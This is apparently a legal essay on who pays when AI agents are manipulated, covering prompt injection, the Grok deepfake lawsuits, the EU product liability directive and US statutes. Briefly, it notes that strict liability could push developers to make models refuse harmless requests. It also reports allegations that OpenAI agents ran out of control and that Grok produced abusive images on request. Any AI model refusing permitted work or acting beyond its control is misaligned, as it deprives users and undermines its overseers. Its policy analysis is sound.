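Suppose a supplier of payment agents would make $100,000 if customers knew its agent was hard to fool and $20,000 if they knew it was easy to fool, and thinks the two equally likely. If the law lets it hide bad results, customers are somewhat suspicious of silence, and a silent supplier makes $50,000. A supplier that tests can announce a good result and hide a bad one, so it makes $75,000 on average, a gain of $25,000 from testing. If it must publish every result, customers know that a silent supplier simply hasn't tested. It then makes $55,000 without a test and an average of $60,000 with one, a gain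 of only $5,000. A test that costs $10,000 is worth buying only if the supplier may hide the result. (These figures are invented too.)

Requiring companies to publish test results can discourage testing, but it also informs customers, so Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall. If suppliers are strictly liable, the choice between them makes no difference in their basic model, because customers expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk.

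The model has limited relevance to the accounting firm. In the model, the harm falls on buyers, but the firm's client never bought the agent. The model's companies also choose their precautions before they learn the risk, and its courts set the standard of care correctly, so no company is liable for ignoring a test result. The model therefore supports the worry about compulsory disclosure better than the worry about notice.

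The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem by making testing mandatory. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing, document it, and give regulators the documentation on request. They don't have to publish all of it, so a victim may never see the result that matters. For products sold from 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules also let a court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. These rules make it less advantageous to hide a report, but not to avoid commissioning one. They also don't cover purely financial losses like the client's.

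California requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. A risk is catastrophic under the statute if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A weakness that lets a thief take $1 million from one client falls far below that threshold. Neither the California statute nor the EU's testing duty gives companies immunity for complying, so victims keep all their claims.

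Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could also require a developer that wrongfully injured someone to pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for risks of that kind. If a similar rule added $200,000 to what the accounting firm owed after a theft when it had not tested, not testing would cost the firm $5,000 a year under several liability, compared with $4,000 for telephone calls. The firm would then have a reason to test if the test cost less than the $1,000 difference.

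Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties would be enough for advanced AI, partly because a developer facing bankruptcy has little more to lose, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before anyone is harmed. For payment agents, that duty would naturally fall to the supplier, which could test one product for thousands of customers. Each accounting firm would only need to check its own settings and payment limits.

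## What do AI statutes and the first AI lawsuits say about the division?

Of the main AI liability statutes, only the EU's new law on defective products expressly addresses an outsider who exploits a weakness. It favours the victim but covers injuries and damaged property, not stolen money. American statutes mostly leave the division of fault between attacker and deployer to ordinary state law, and the first lawsuits have not produced a ruling on it.

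### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and "the comparative fault of any other person or entity" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

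An accounting firm sued in California therefore could not argue in its defense that its AI agent had acted on its own, but it could still argue that a thief had manipulated the agent and deserved most of the fault.

Lawmakers added the wording on comparative fault after TechNet, which represents technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it helped to show that somebody else was at fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) says in response that defendants could still present relevant evidence. A later analysis by the California Legislature records that Senate amendments then put this into the bill. Given that history, a claimant could hardly argue that AB 316 stops a deployer from blaming an attacker.

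The committee's staff knew of no defendant who had won by blaming the AI. They cited Air Canada, which tried to do so after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. California's ban on this defense may matter more in front of a jury. Some of the mock jurors tested by Nguyen and colleagues blamed the AI system itself, and the ban prohibits a defendant's lawyer from encouraging jurors to do so.

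In California, the firm may not save much money by blaming the thief. Since 1986 the state has limited each defendant's liability for non-economic loss to its own percentage of fault, but it has generally kept joint and several liability for economic loss. The client's stolen million is economic loss, so the firm would probably owe a blameless client all of it.

### Colorado's rule for discrimination cases

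On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the state's 2024 AI act. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it. Section 6-1-1707 covers lawsuits under the state's anti-discrimination laws. If an automated system materially influenced an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them or lend to them, the court must divide fault "among deployers and developers based on their relative fault".

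Colorado's § 6-1-1707 does not mention outside attackers. Suppose a saboteur circulates a CV template with hidden text that makes an employer's screening tool reject older applicants. One rejected applicant loses $100,000 and sues. A jury that could assign fault to all three parties might give the saboteur 50%, the employer 30% and the tool's developer 20%. If § 6-1-1707 requires the court to divide all the fault between the two companies, the employer owes $60,000 and the developer $40,000. If the court may also assign fault to the saboteur under Colorado's general law, the employer might owe only $30,000 and the developer $20,000.

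The wording fits the first reading better. But the section preserves existing law in several places, and its drafters were probably thinking of disputes between companies, not sabotage. No court has interpreted it yet.

The Act also requires developers to tell deployers about a system's known limitations and risks, and to notify them directly of important updates. These documents would help prove notice. The Act voids most contract terms that would make one company cover another's liability for the other company's own part in the discrimination. An indemnity like the one in OpenAI's standard terms could therefore fail in a discrimination case, but the Act would not affect it in the accounting firm's case, because paying an invoice is not a decision the Act covers.

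### The EU's rule on third parties

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products, including software, that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, but a victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

Under Article 12 of the directive, a victim can collect the whole loss from any company liable for it. Under Article 13, a company cannot pay less because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. Recital 55, part of the directive's explanatory introduction, gives the example of a third party "exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability". A court may still reduce the award for the victim's own fault, such as carelessly failing to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

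In the pharmacy example, a hacker manipulates the pharmacy's AI agent into sending a patient the wrong medicine. If the patient loses €1,000,000 and a jury would assign the pharmacy 30% of the fault, the pharmacy would owe €300,000 under several liability. Under the directive, it would owe the full amount if the agent was defective, the pharmacy counted as its manufacturer and national law compensated every part of the loss. National law would determine whether the pharmacy could recover anything from the hacker.

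The pharmacy's knowledge of the weakness hardly affects this result, since it is already liable for the full loss and ignorance is a poor defence. A manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time, but the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company knew. Researchers have written about prompt injection for years, so the defence would probably fail.

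The parties would argue instead about whether the agent was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Under Recital 55, a weakness is not necessarily a defect just because a hacker exploits it. The pharmacy could say that every language model has this weakness. The patient could answer that people do not expect a pharmacy's agent to take orders from strangers, and that a check by a pharmacist would have made the product safe despite the model's weakness. The patient has the better argument, because the directive applies the test to the whole product. A warning that the agent might make mistakes would not help the pharmacy much, since a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

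The accounting firm's client can recover nothing under these rules, which compensate individuals for death, injury, damaged property and the destruction of private data. The rules exclude purely financial loss, property used only for work, and breaches of privacy. If an attacker made a home assistant delete a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them, but if the assistant were made to publish the photographs instead, the family would have to rely on data protection law or national law.

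### When a deployer counts as a manufacturer

The directive mainly makes manufacturers liable, and its definition includes some deployers.

| What the deployer did | Does it count as the manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| Bought an agent and used it as supplied | Normally not |
| Sold or supplied an agent under its own name or trademark | Yes |
| Built an agent for its own use | Yes |
| Substantially modified an agent outside the supplier's control, then put it into service | Yes |

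Product safety law may define which modifications are substantial. If it does not, a modification must meet two conditions to count as substantial. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. A pharmacy that bought a chatbot to answer questions and then connected it to its medicine-dispensing system would probably meet this test, but turning on a feature the supplier had designed and assessed would not.

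A company that modified a product can escape liability by proving that the damage related to a part it did not change. The pharmacy might argue that the chatbot was already easy to fool when it arrived, but the patient came to harm because the pharmacy had changed the chatbot by giving it power over medicine.

The developer of the underlying model might also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. It has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product, so it would argue that its model was suitable for answering questions and that the pharmacy should never have let it dispense drugs. The two companies could divide the liability between themselves under national law, but their contracts could not reduce what either owed the patient.

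A deployer that only used someone else's agent may still be liable under national law for negligence or breach of contract. Article 13 does not apply to those claims, so the attacker's conduct could reduce what the deployer owes if national law allows it.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets risk-management rules for companies but gives victims no right to compensation and does not divide fault. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting their weaknesses. Article 26 requires deployers of these systems to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Deployers who have reason to think a system presents a serious enough risk must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities.

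An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The accounting firm's invoice agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the firm would not have these duties even then.

The Act could still help some victims prove their case. Under the product liability directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, though the company can rebut the presumption. A national court could also treat ignoring the duty to stop using a dangerous system as evidence of carelessness. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on negligence claims about AI but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's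 law.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not enacted a general rule on who pays for harm from AI. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would apply product liability standards to AI tools. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, takes this approach. It would let people sue developers over defective design or missing warnings, and would generally treat a deployer like a developer only if the deployer had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. A deployer that had merely ignored a warning seems to fit neither category, which would leave its client with a claim under state law. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

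### The xAI image cases

The largest group of relevant lawsuits concerns Grok, which runs on X and in its own app. Users could tag Grok in a public post and ask it to edit somebody's photograph, and it would post the result in reply. xAI opened image generation to all X users in December 2025 and restricted it again on 8 January 2026, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). The claimants' lawyers say Grok produced hundreds of thousands of increasingly explicit images of women and children around that time.

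In these cases, a user deliberately harms someone with a system that xAI supplies, and the victim sues xAI. No ruling reported so far has decided whether xAI was at fault or what share of the fault the users should bear.

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January 2026. She says Grok made sexual images from real photographs of her, including some from her childhood. Her claims include negligence, defective design and unjust enrichment, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). The case moved almost immediately from New York state court to federal court, and her lawyers have since filed an amended complaint, according to C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026).

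Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in California on 18 November. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises her complaint, which alleges that several accounts replied to her photograph with requests for sexual images and that Grok posted them. Some of the images showed her without her hijab. She says that after she reported the images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else.

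#### What xAI allegedly knew

The complaints allege both general and specific knowledge. A class action filed in California on 23 January alleges that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). There was plenty of public evidence of that danger. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* cites estimates that 98% of online deepfakes were pornographic by 2023.

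St. Clair alleges more specifically that she asked publicly and privately for the images to come down and that xAI failed to act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). If she can prove this, her requests are good evidence that xAI had notice when it left images online or let Grok make more. To show what xAI knew before Grok made the first image, she would need earlier complaints, internal tests or the general evidence.

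In August another proposed class action went further, alleging that xAI knowingly allows such images and also trains Grok on them (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). The allegation is unproven, but if xAI did train Grok on the images, it would have trouble presenting itself as another victim of its users.

#### xAI's defences

In a proposed class action in San José, xAI asked the judge to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. It relied on X's terms of service, which have directed users to sue in northern Texas since November 2024. Three of the four claimants used X but dispute that they accepted the terms. One of them opened his account in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to alter childhood photographs of her, and nobody claims that she used X. The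 judge refused both requests in late September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling did not decide who was at fault.

xAI may also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The victims would reply that the users provided only a request and that Grok made the image. If a court accepted the defence, xAI could owe nothing for the images, however much it had known. How far Section 230 protects what an AI system generates is unsettled.

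The users in these cases did not need much skill. The claimants in San José say that instructions as plain as "Remove her clothes" worked. Unlike in prompt injection and most jailbreaks, nobody had to trick the system into ignoring its safeguards. A ruling against xAI would therefore be useful mainly against a deployer that knew of an easy attack and had no real defence. It would not establish that a company is liable when a skilled attacker defeats a serious defence.

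### xAI sues a user

In one lawsuit, a deployer comes close to asking a court to divide responsibility between itself and an alleged attacker. In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a user it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. Citing an indemnity in its terms of service, xAI wants him to pay for the lawsuits his alleged victims have brought against the company, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). The case went to Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas, and no ruling has been reported.

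xAI's terms prohibit users from undressing real people or sexualising children. The company says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the national clearing house for missing and exploited children, and that these led to at least 244 arrests. The figures support its argument that it acts against abusers. They are also evidence that it knew about abuse on a large scale by July, though they prove less about January. Techdirt, which is sharply critical of the company, points out that Musk had himself asked Grok for a picture of him in a bikini and replied "perfect".

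A court could enforce the indemnity without comparing the two sides' fault. If it applied in full, the user would owe everything and xAI nothing, even if a jury in a victim's case had given xAI most of the blame. If Texas law governs the contract, xAI can make the user pay for xAI's own negligence only if the agreement specifically provides for that. The clause also does not reduce what victims can claim from xAI, and xAI can recover from an individual user only what that user can pay.

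An accounting firm could not use this strategy against the thief, who never accepted its terms, but a deployer might use it against a jailbreaker who can afford to pay.

### Minnesota's law on the tool itself

Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to $500,000 (TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026)). The law makes companies responsible for supplying the tool, even though the user chooses the victim and types the request.

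xAI challenged the law with the support of the US Justice Department. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, reports that Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it while the case continues. Frank described the ban on supplying such tools as "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology". That was a preliminary decision about whether the state could enforce its law, and it did not find that xAI had broken it. Nor does the ban excuse the users, so the state can pursue the company without first deciding how much of the blame is theirs.

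### OpenAI and Hugging Face

A public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September 2026 over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The central allegation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, is that OpenAI knew hundreds of its AI agents were out of control but failed to restrain them. No court has ruled on the allegation yet.

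Knowledge matters as much here as in the accounting firm's case, but the complaint blames OpenAI's own agents, so there is no attacker to whom a jury could assign most of the fault. AB 316 could therefore matter more, because a company in this position has an obvious reason to say that its agents acted on their own. The statute may not apply, however, because it covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the group that sued is not the company whose systems the agents entered.

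In *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, Kovacs (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question. Anthropic has an interest in how courts answer that question, but its description is accurate on the present record.

### No ruling on prompt injection

No court appears to have ruled on a prompt injection victim's claim against the deployer of the AI system, and no such claim appears to be pending. In *OpenEvidence*, the company that ran the AI system sued the alleged attacker. The table shows how closely the other cases resemble the accounting firm's.

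| Case | Separate wrongdoer? | Did someone manipulate the AI? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *St. Clair* | Yes, Grok's users | Users made requests that Grok allegedly followed | In federal court, no known ruling on fault |
| San José class action | Yes, Grok's users | Same | Judge refused to pause or move it |
| *Al-Khatahtbeh* | Yes, Grok's users | Same | Filed in November 2026 |
| xAI's suit against a user | Yes, the user is the defendant | Same | No known ruling |
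| Hugging Face suit | No | No, the agents allegedly acted by themselves | No known ruling on fault |
| Air Canada | No | No, the chatbot gave wrong information | Airline lost in 2024 |

The lack of cases probably has several causes. Many attacks cause small losses, and a company may choose to refund its customers, as Bankr promised to do, rather than defend its security in public. Business customers may have to take their disputes to private arbitration. Some victims may never learn that hidden text manipulated an agent, because the theft looks like ordinary invoice fraud.

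## How much of the loss should a knowing deployer bear?

The first court to decide a prompt injection claim will have to follow its state's rules on shared fault, but legislators can change those rules and judges can sometimes develop them. Almost everyone who has proposed a rule would make a careless deployer pay something. They mainly disagree about who should bear the attacker's share when the attacker will never pay it, and whether even a careful deployer should be liable. Each position resembles existing law somewhere, but all of them are still proposals when applied to manipulated AI systems.

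### The cheapest way to prevent the loss

Guido Calabresi, who later decided *Zuchowicz* as a judge, argued in 1970 that a loss should usually fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) proposed that judges decide which party was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result, without having to make the comparison themselves. In the accounting firm's case, that party is fairly clearly the firm, because it decided what its agent could do, while the client may not have known that an agent was reading the email.

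A rule about who pays only influences people who expect to pay. A thief may not expect to, even though he is literally the cheapest cost avoider, since he could prevent the theft at no cost by not stealing. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, since he can't lose more than he has. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who cannot pay from those who never come to court. Many attackers probably cannot pay and never come to court, so the victim bears whatever share of the loss a court assigns to them.

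That also affects precautions. Suppose a deployer can spend $200,000 to remove a 50% chance of a $1,000,000 loss. The expected loss is $500,000, so the precaution is well worth buying. A deployer that expects to pay 30% of the loss has only $150,000 at stake and will skip it. One that expects to pay everything has $500,000 at stake and will buy it. If s is the share it expects to pay, a deployer that cares only about money buys the precaution when:

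$$s > \frac{B}{P \times L}$$

With these invented figures, the deployer buys the precaution only if its share of the loss exceeds 40%. Under several liability, where each party pays only its own share, the deployer's knowledge of the weakness could raise its share above that level. If ignoring a warning would raise the jury's figure from 30% to 60%, the deployer has $300,000 at stake and buys the precaution. But it would have to predict the jury's percentage, which a deployer that owes the whole loss doesn't have to do, and juries have given careless parties anything from 2% to 80%.

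Full liability works less well against a small company. A start-up with $300,000 can lose no more than that, so it has $150,000 at stake and skips the precaution, just as if the jury had given it 30%. One remedy Shavell considers is compulsory insurance, which works if the insurer can see how careful the company is. An insurer could easily check that an agent has a payment limit and charge a lower premium. Checking that staff telephone before each payment is much harder, and in Shavell's model a fully insured company takes no precautions if its insurer can't observe them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, adds that insurance requirements may keep some companies with few assets out of an activity they should take part in.

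Another argument for full liability is that the deployer profits from the agent. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), which concerned a fire started by a traction engine, an English judge said that if a dangerous machine doesn't earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. A company can also spread a loss among its customers, as Justice Traynor of California argued in *Escola* (1944). If the accounting firm has 500 clients and an expected loss of $10,000 a year, it can spread that loss by adding $20 to each client's annual bill, instead of leaving one client to lose a million dollars.

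According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo doubts that courts can reliably identify the cheapest cost avoider, because technology changes too fast and costs are too uncertain. AI presents this difficulty too. If the agent's supplier could protect 1,000 firms with a $200,000 redesign, the cost would be $200 per firm, less than the $1,500 the accounting firm would spend on a payment limit. But if the supplier and the accounting firm were both careless and are jointly liable, the client can be paid before anyone settles which of them should have acted.

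### Careless people and criminals

The case against the deployer is that it committed an "enabling tort", the term law professor Robert Rabin used in his 1999 essay *Enabling Torts* for a careless act that gives somebody else the opportunity to do wrong. Goldberg and Zipursky list drivers who leave their keys in cars, hosts whose drunk guests drive home, and gun makers whose marketing makes criminal misuse easier. Courts have long recognised such claims and have become more willing to do so, according to *Tort Law and Criminal Behavior (Guns)*.

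Goldberg and Zipursky object to treating enabling as ordinary negligence because they think a tort is a wrong done to a particular person, not just antisocial behaviour that leads to harm. The accounting firm's client can answer that objection, because the firm had undertaken to look after this client's affairs. Even so, the idea of an enabling tort explains why the firm is liable but doesn't establish that the firm should also pay the thief's share.

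First-year law students usually begin by thinking that the mugger should be liable for a mugging and the "merely" negligent defendant should not, according to *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*. A milder form of this intuition supports several liability. On this view, a firm that failed to make a telephone call should pay much less than the thief because what it did was much less wrong.

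Because the thief pays nothing, several liability can leave the blameless client bearing more of the loss than the careless firm. A defender of the rule could answer that most victims of theft bear their own losses and can insure against them. Shavell makes a similar point about well-informed victims, who would buy cover against people unable to pay, as drivers do against uninsured motorists. That argument is reasonable for a large company with a risk department, but weak for someone who had no idea that an AI agent could move their money.

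Full liability might also drive useful services off the market. Suppose an AI system that answers health questions earns its deployer $100,000 a year and is worth another $500,000 to people who never pay for it. Attackers cause $200,000 of harm a year through it despite every reasonable precaution. Society gains a net $400,000 a year from the system, but a deployer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $100,000 and shut it down. Ramakrishnan thinks this has probably happened with some vaccines, and that general-purpose AI models are especially likely to benefit people who don't pay for them.

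This is a strong argument against making careful deployers pay, but a much weaker defence of the careless accounting firm. Under negligence law, the deployer of the health service would owe nothing, because it had taken every reasonable precaution. It would still face the risk of a mistaken verdict and the cost of lawyers, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges, but courts can reduce both by dismissing weak claims early.

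### Liability whatever the deployer knew

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would make developers of advanced AI strictly liable. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger already have to compensate those they injure, even if they were careful. If the same rule applied to the accounting firm, the firm would be liable whether it had ignored three warnings or had never heard of prompt injection. Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophes rather than false invoices, but the principle that whoever creates a risk should bear its cost applies to both.

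Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field. Strict liability also rewards precautions that nobody yet expects. Suppose the usual precaution against an attack costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a $1,000,000 loss from 50% to 10%. The remaining expected loss is $100,000, so if an engineer then finds a way to eliminate it for $50,000, the new precaution is worth buying. Under negligence, a company that has taken the usual precaution owes nothing, so it has no financial reason to buy the new one. A strictly liable company would buy it, because it pays the full loss.

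However, strict liability alone doesn't determine how much the deployer pays. If a state made deployers strictly liable but still let juries assign more than half the loss to the attacker, some deployers would take less care than they do now. The table shows this for the $200,000 precaution that leaves a 10% risk.

| Rule and deployer's share | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Does it buy? |
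|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, 45% | $225,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Strict liability, 45% | $225,000 | $45,000 | No, it saves only $180,000 |
| Strict liability, 100% | $500,000 | $100,000 | Yes, it saves $400,000 |

Under negligence, a deployer that takes proper care avoids all liability, so it has a stronger incentive to take care than under strict liability. Shavell proved this for people with few assets, and it also holds for a deployer that bears only a small share of the fault.

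Weil responds to the worry about useful services by proposing that governments subsidise them directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave individual decisions distorted. If a user asks for code that could conceivably help a criminal, a strictly liable developer has a reason to make its model refuse, even when the user is almost certainly harmless and the developer receives a generous grant. A subsidy precise enough to fix that would be very hard to run. Ramakrishnan seems right, at least for ordinary misuse.

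A narrower version would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Courts have generally refused to treat selling a dangerous item as an abnormally dangerous activity, and the *Restatement (Third)* excludes activities in common use. Paying invoices with an AI agent would be unlikely to qualify. Weil would prefer legislation to waiting for judges. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which Weil was still advocating strict liability, compulsory insurance and broader punitive damages.

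### A special rule for careless AI deployers

Nguyen and colleagues would keep the requirement of carelessness and change only the payment rule, making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable. This has some precedent. Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability in negligence cases but keep joint and several liability for certain kinds of pollution. In their experiment, learning about joint and several liability made participants only 0.6 percentage points more likely to assign the deployer some fault. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that jurors would seldom invent fault to get a victim paid, though the margin of error runs from −6.4 to 7.5 points.

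As worded, the proposal wouldn't help the accounting firm's client. It covers harm from the unintentional acts of two or more parties who carelessly deployed or used an AI system, but the thief acted on purpose. A legislature that wanted the firm to pay the thief's share would have to write that into the law.

A special rule for AI is also hard to justify. Suppose a jury in a state with several liability assigns a firm 30% of the fault for a $1,000,000 loss. If a human clerk had paid the false invoice, the firm would owe $300,000. If an AI agent had paid it, the firm would owe the full $1,000,000 under the special rule. The firm might then keep the clerk even if the agent was harder to fool. Nguyen and colleagues could reply that jurors blame AI systems in a way that can leave victims without full compensation, but only a minority of the answers in their experiment did this. A rule for anyone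 who carelessly fails to prevent a foreseeable crime, like § 14 of the Restatement, would treat the clerk and the agent alike.

The burden could also fall on the wrong company. If a florist has 10% of the fault for a $1,000,000 loss and the start-up that supplied its agent has 90% but is bankrupt, the florist owes a blameless victim the full $1,000,000. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their rule could be costly for small and medium-sized businesses, but think stronger incentives for safety are worth the cost.

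### Victims who can take care, and attackers who can pay

In Shavell's model, victims can do nothing to prevent the harm. Suppose instead that the victim could remove the same 50% risk for $20,000, while the deployer would have to spend $200,000. If the deployer always pays the entire loss, the victim has no financial reason to act, and the deployer spends ten times as much as necessary. Modestly reducing the award for careless victims fixes this. If the victim would lose 10% of the award, it has $50,000 at stake and spends the $20,000. Joint and several liability already allows such a reduction, so supporters of full liability can compensate victims and still encourage them to be careful. But victims can only take precautions they know about, so a deployer that knew of the weakness and told nobody has little right to complain that its customers were unprepared.

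Some attackers can also be deterred. A company might stand to gain $400,000 by manipulating a competitor's AI system, causing a $1,000,000 loss, with a 50% chance of getting caught. If it would owe only its 70% share of the loss, it expects to pay $350,000 and goes ahead. If it would owe the whole loss, it expects to pay $500,000 and doesn't. It therefore seems sensible that Section 12 of the Restatement's volume on apportionment makes intentional wrongdoers jointly and severally liable, whatever rule applies to careless ones.

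Making the deployer liable for the full amount as well doesn't excuse such an attacker, and it may help to catch him. A firm that has paid the thief's $700,000 share has a strong reason to look for him, and it has the emails and payment records. Under several liability, the client has most of the reason to look but doesn't have the emails or records. Shavell notes that the threat of prison can deter attackers who have no money when the threat of a lawsuit doesn't.

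### Should knowledge count in itself?

Suppose two accounting firms receive the same warning from their supplier. The partner at the first firm reads it and decides that making telephone calls as a precaution is too much trouble, while the partner at the second leaves it unopened for six months. The calls would have cost each firm $4,000, and both firms lose the same sum without them. On a purely economic view, the firms should bear the same share of the loss, because knowledge matters only as evidence of the risk, and so of how much care was due. A court that assigned 60% of the loss to the first firm and 30% to the second would reward firms for leaving warnings unread.

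Most people would still think worse of the first partner, who chose to risk a client's money for the firm's convenience, and they have a point. Someone who overlooks a danger may just be disorganised, whereas someone who understands it and carries on has decided that saving themselves trouble matters more than another person's loss. But the decision deserves the blame, and knowledge alone doesn't show that the decision was bad, since a partner who read the warning, set a payment limit and accepted the small remaining risk also knew that an attack might succeed.

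Two of Goldberg and Zipursky's examples show how much a person's responsibility depends on what they could do about a risk they knew of. A man who hands his car keys to a friend he knows to be drunk is plainly careless towards anyone the friend runs over. Yet in *Zedella v. Gibson* (1995), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a claim against someone who had co-signed a driver's car loan, even assuming the co-signer knew the driver was prone to carelessness. A likely reason for the difference is control, since the first man could have kept the keys. The accounting firm had similar control, because it could have withdrawn the agent's power to make payments at any time.

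Weil gives the defendant's state of mind the least weight, even for punitive damages. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial and causes each of them $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost was $2 billion, and Weil would split that among the victims, giving each another $20 million. The company would owe this even if it had been neither malicious nor reckless. The approach makes sense for disasters so large that no company could pay for them afterwards. It is of little use to the accounting firm's client, whose loss the firm or its insurer might be able to pay in full.

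Courts could consider what each company knew when dividing the loss between them, without making the victim's compensation depend on it. Suppose the supplier had found a specific flaw and hidden it, while the firm knew only of the general danger and carelessly set no limit. The client could collect the full $1,000,000 from either company, and the court could then make the supplier bear, say, $800,000 of it because it hid the flaw. Britain's rule on neglected car updates is similar in that the injured stranger gets paid first and the owner's knowledge matters afterwards. To avoid rewarding ignorance, the court would also have to consider what each company should have known.

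### Customers who were warned

A deployer that told its customers about the weakness has a stronger case for paying less, but only if the warning gave them a useful choice. The bank's customer in *Choice Escrow* had such a choice and turned it down, so it was fair to leave it with the loss. If an accounting firm tells a client that "our AI may make mistakes", the client's only option is to change accountants.

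Even a practical warning may leave the wrong people to prevent the loss. If each of 300 clients could protect itself by spending $500 a year on checking payments, together they would spend $150,000, while the firm could make the telephone calls for $4,000.

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball would let companies and their customers settle more of this by contract. He imagines AI systems negotiating terms for each use, so that a florist might get generous protection and a hospital much less. Developers that took part would receive a shield against tort claims, and customers would know in advance what they could recover instead of waiting for a jury to decide. But a reader of the essay objected that the hardest cases involve injured people who have no contract with the developer. Ball's contracts could include compensation for such people, and he raises the example of a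 prompt injection attack that costs an uninvolved third party money. Those people would have no say in the terms, so legislators would need to set a minimum.

Even a careful warning to the firm's own clients does nothing for a stranger who loses money. Any reduction in the firm's share of the loss for giving a warning should therefore apply only to claims by people who received it and could have acted on it.
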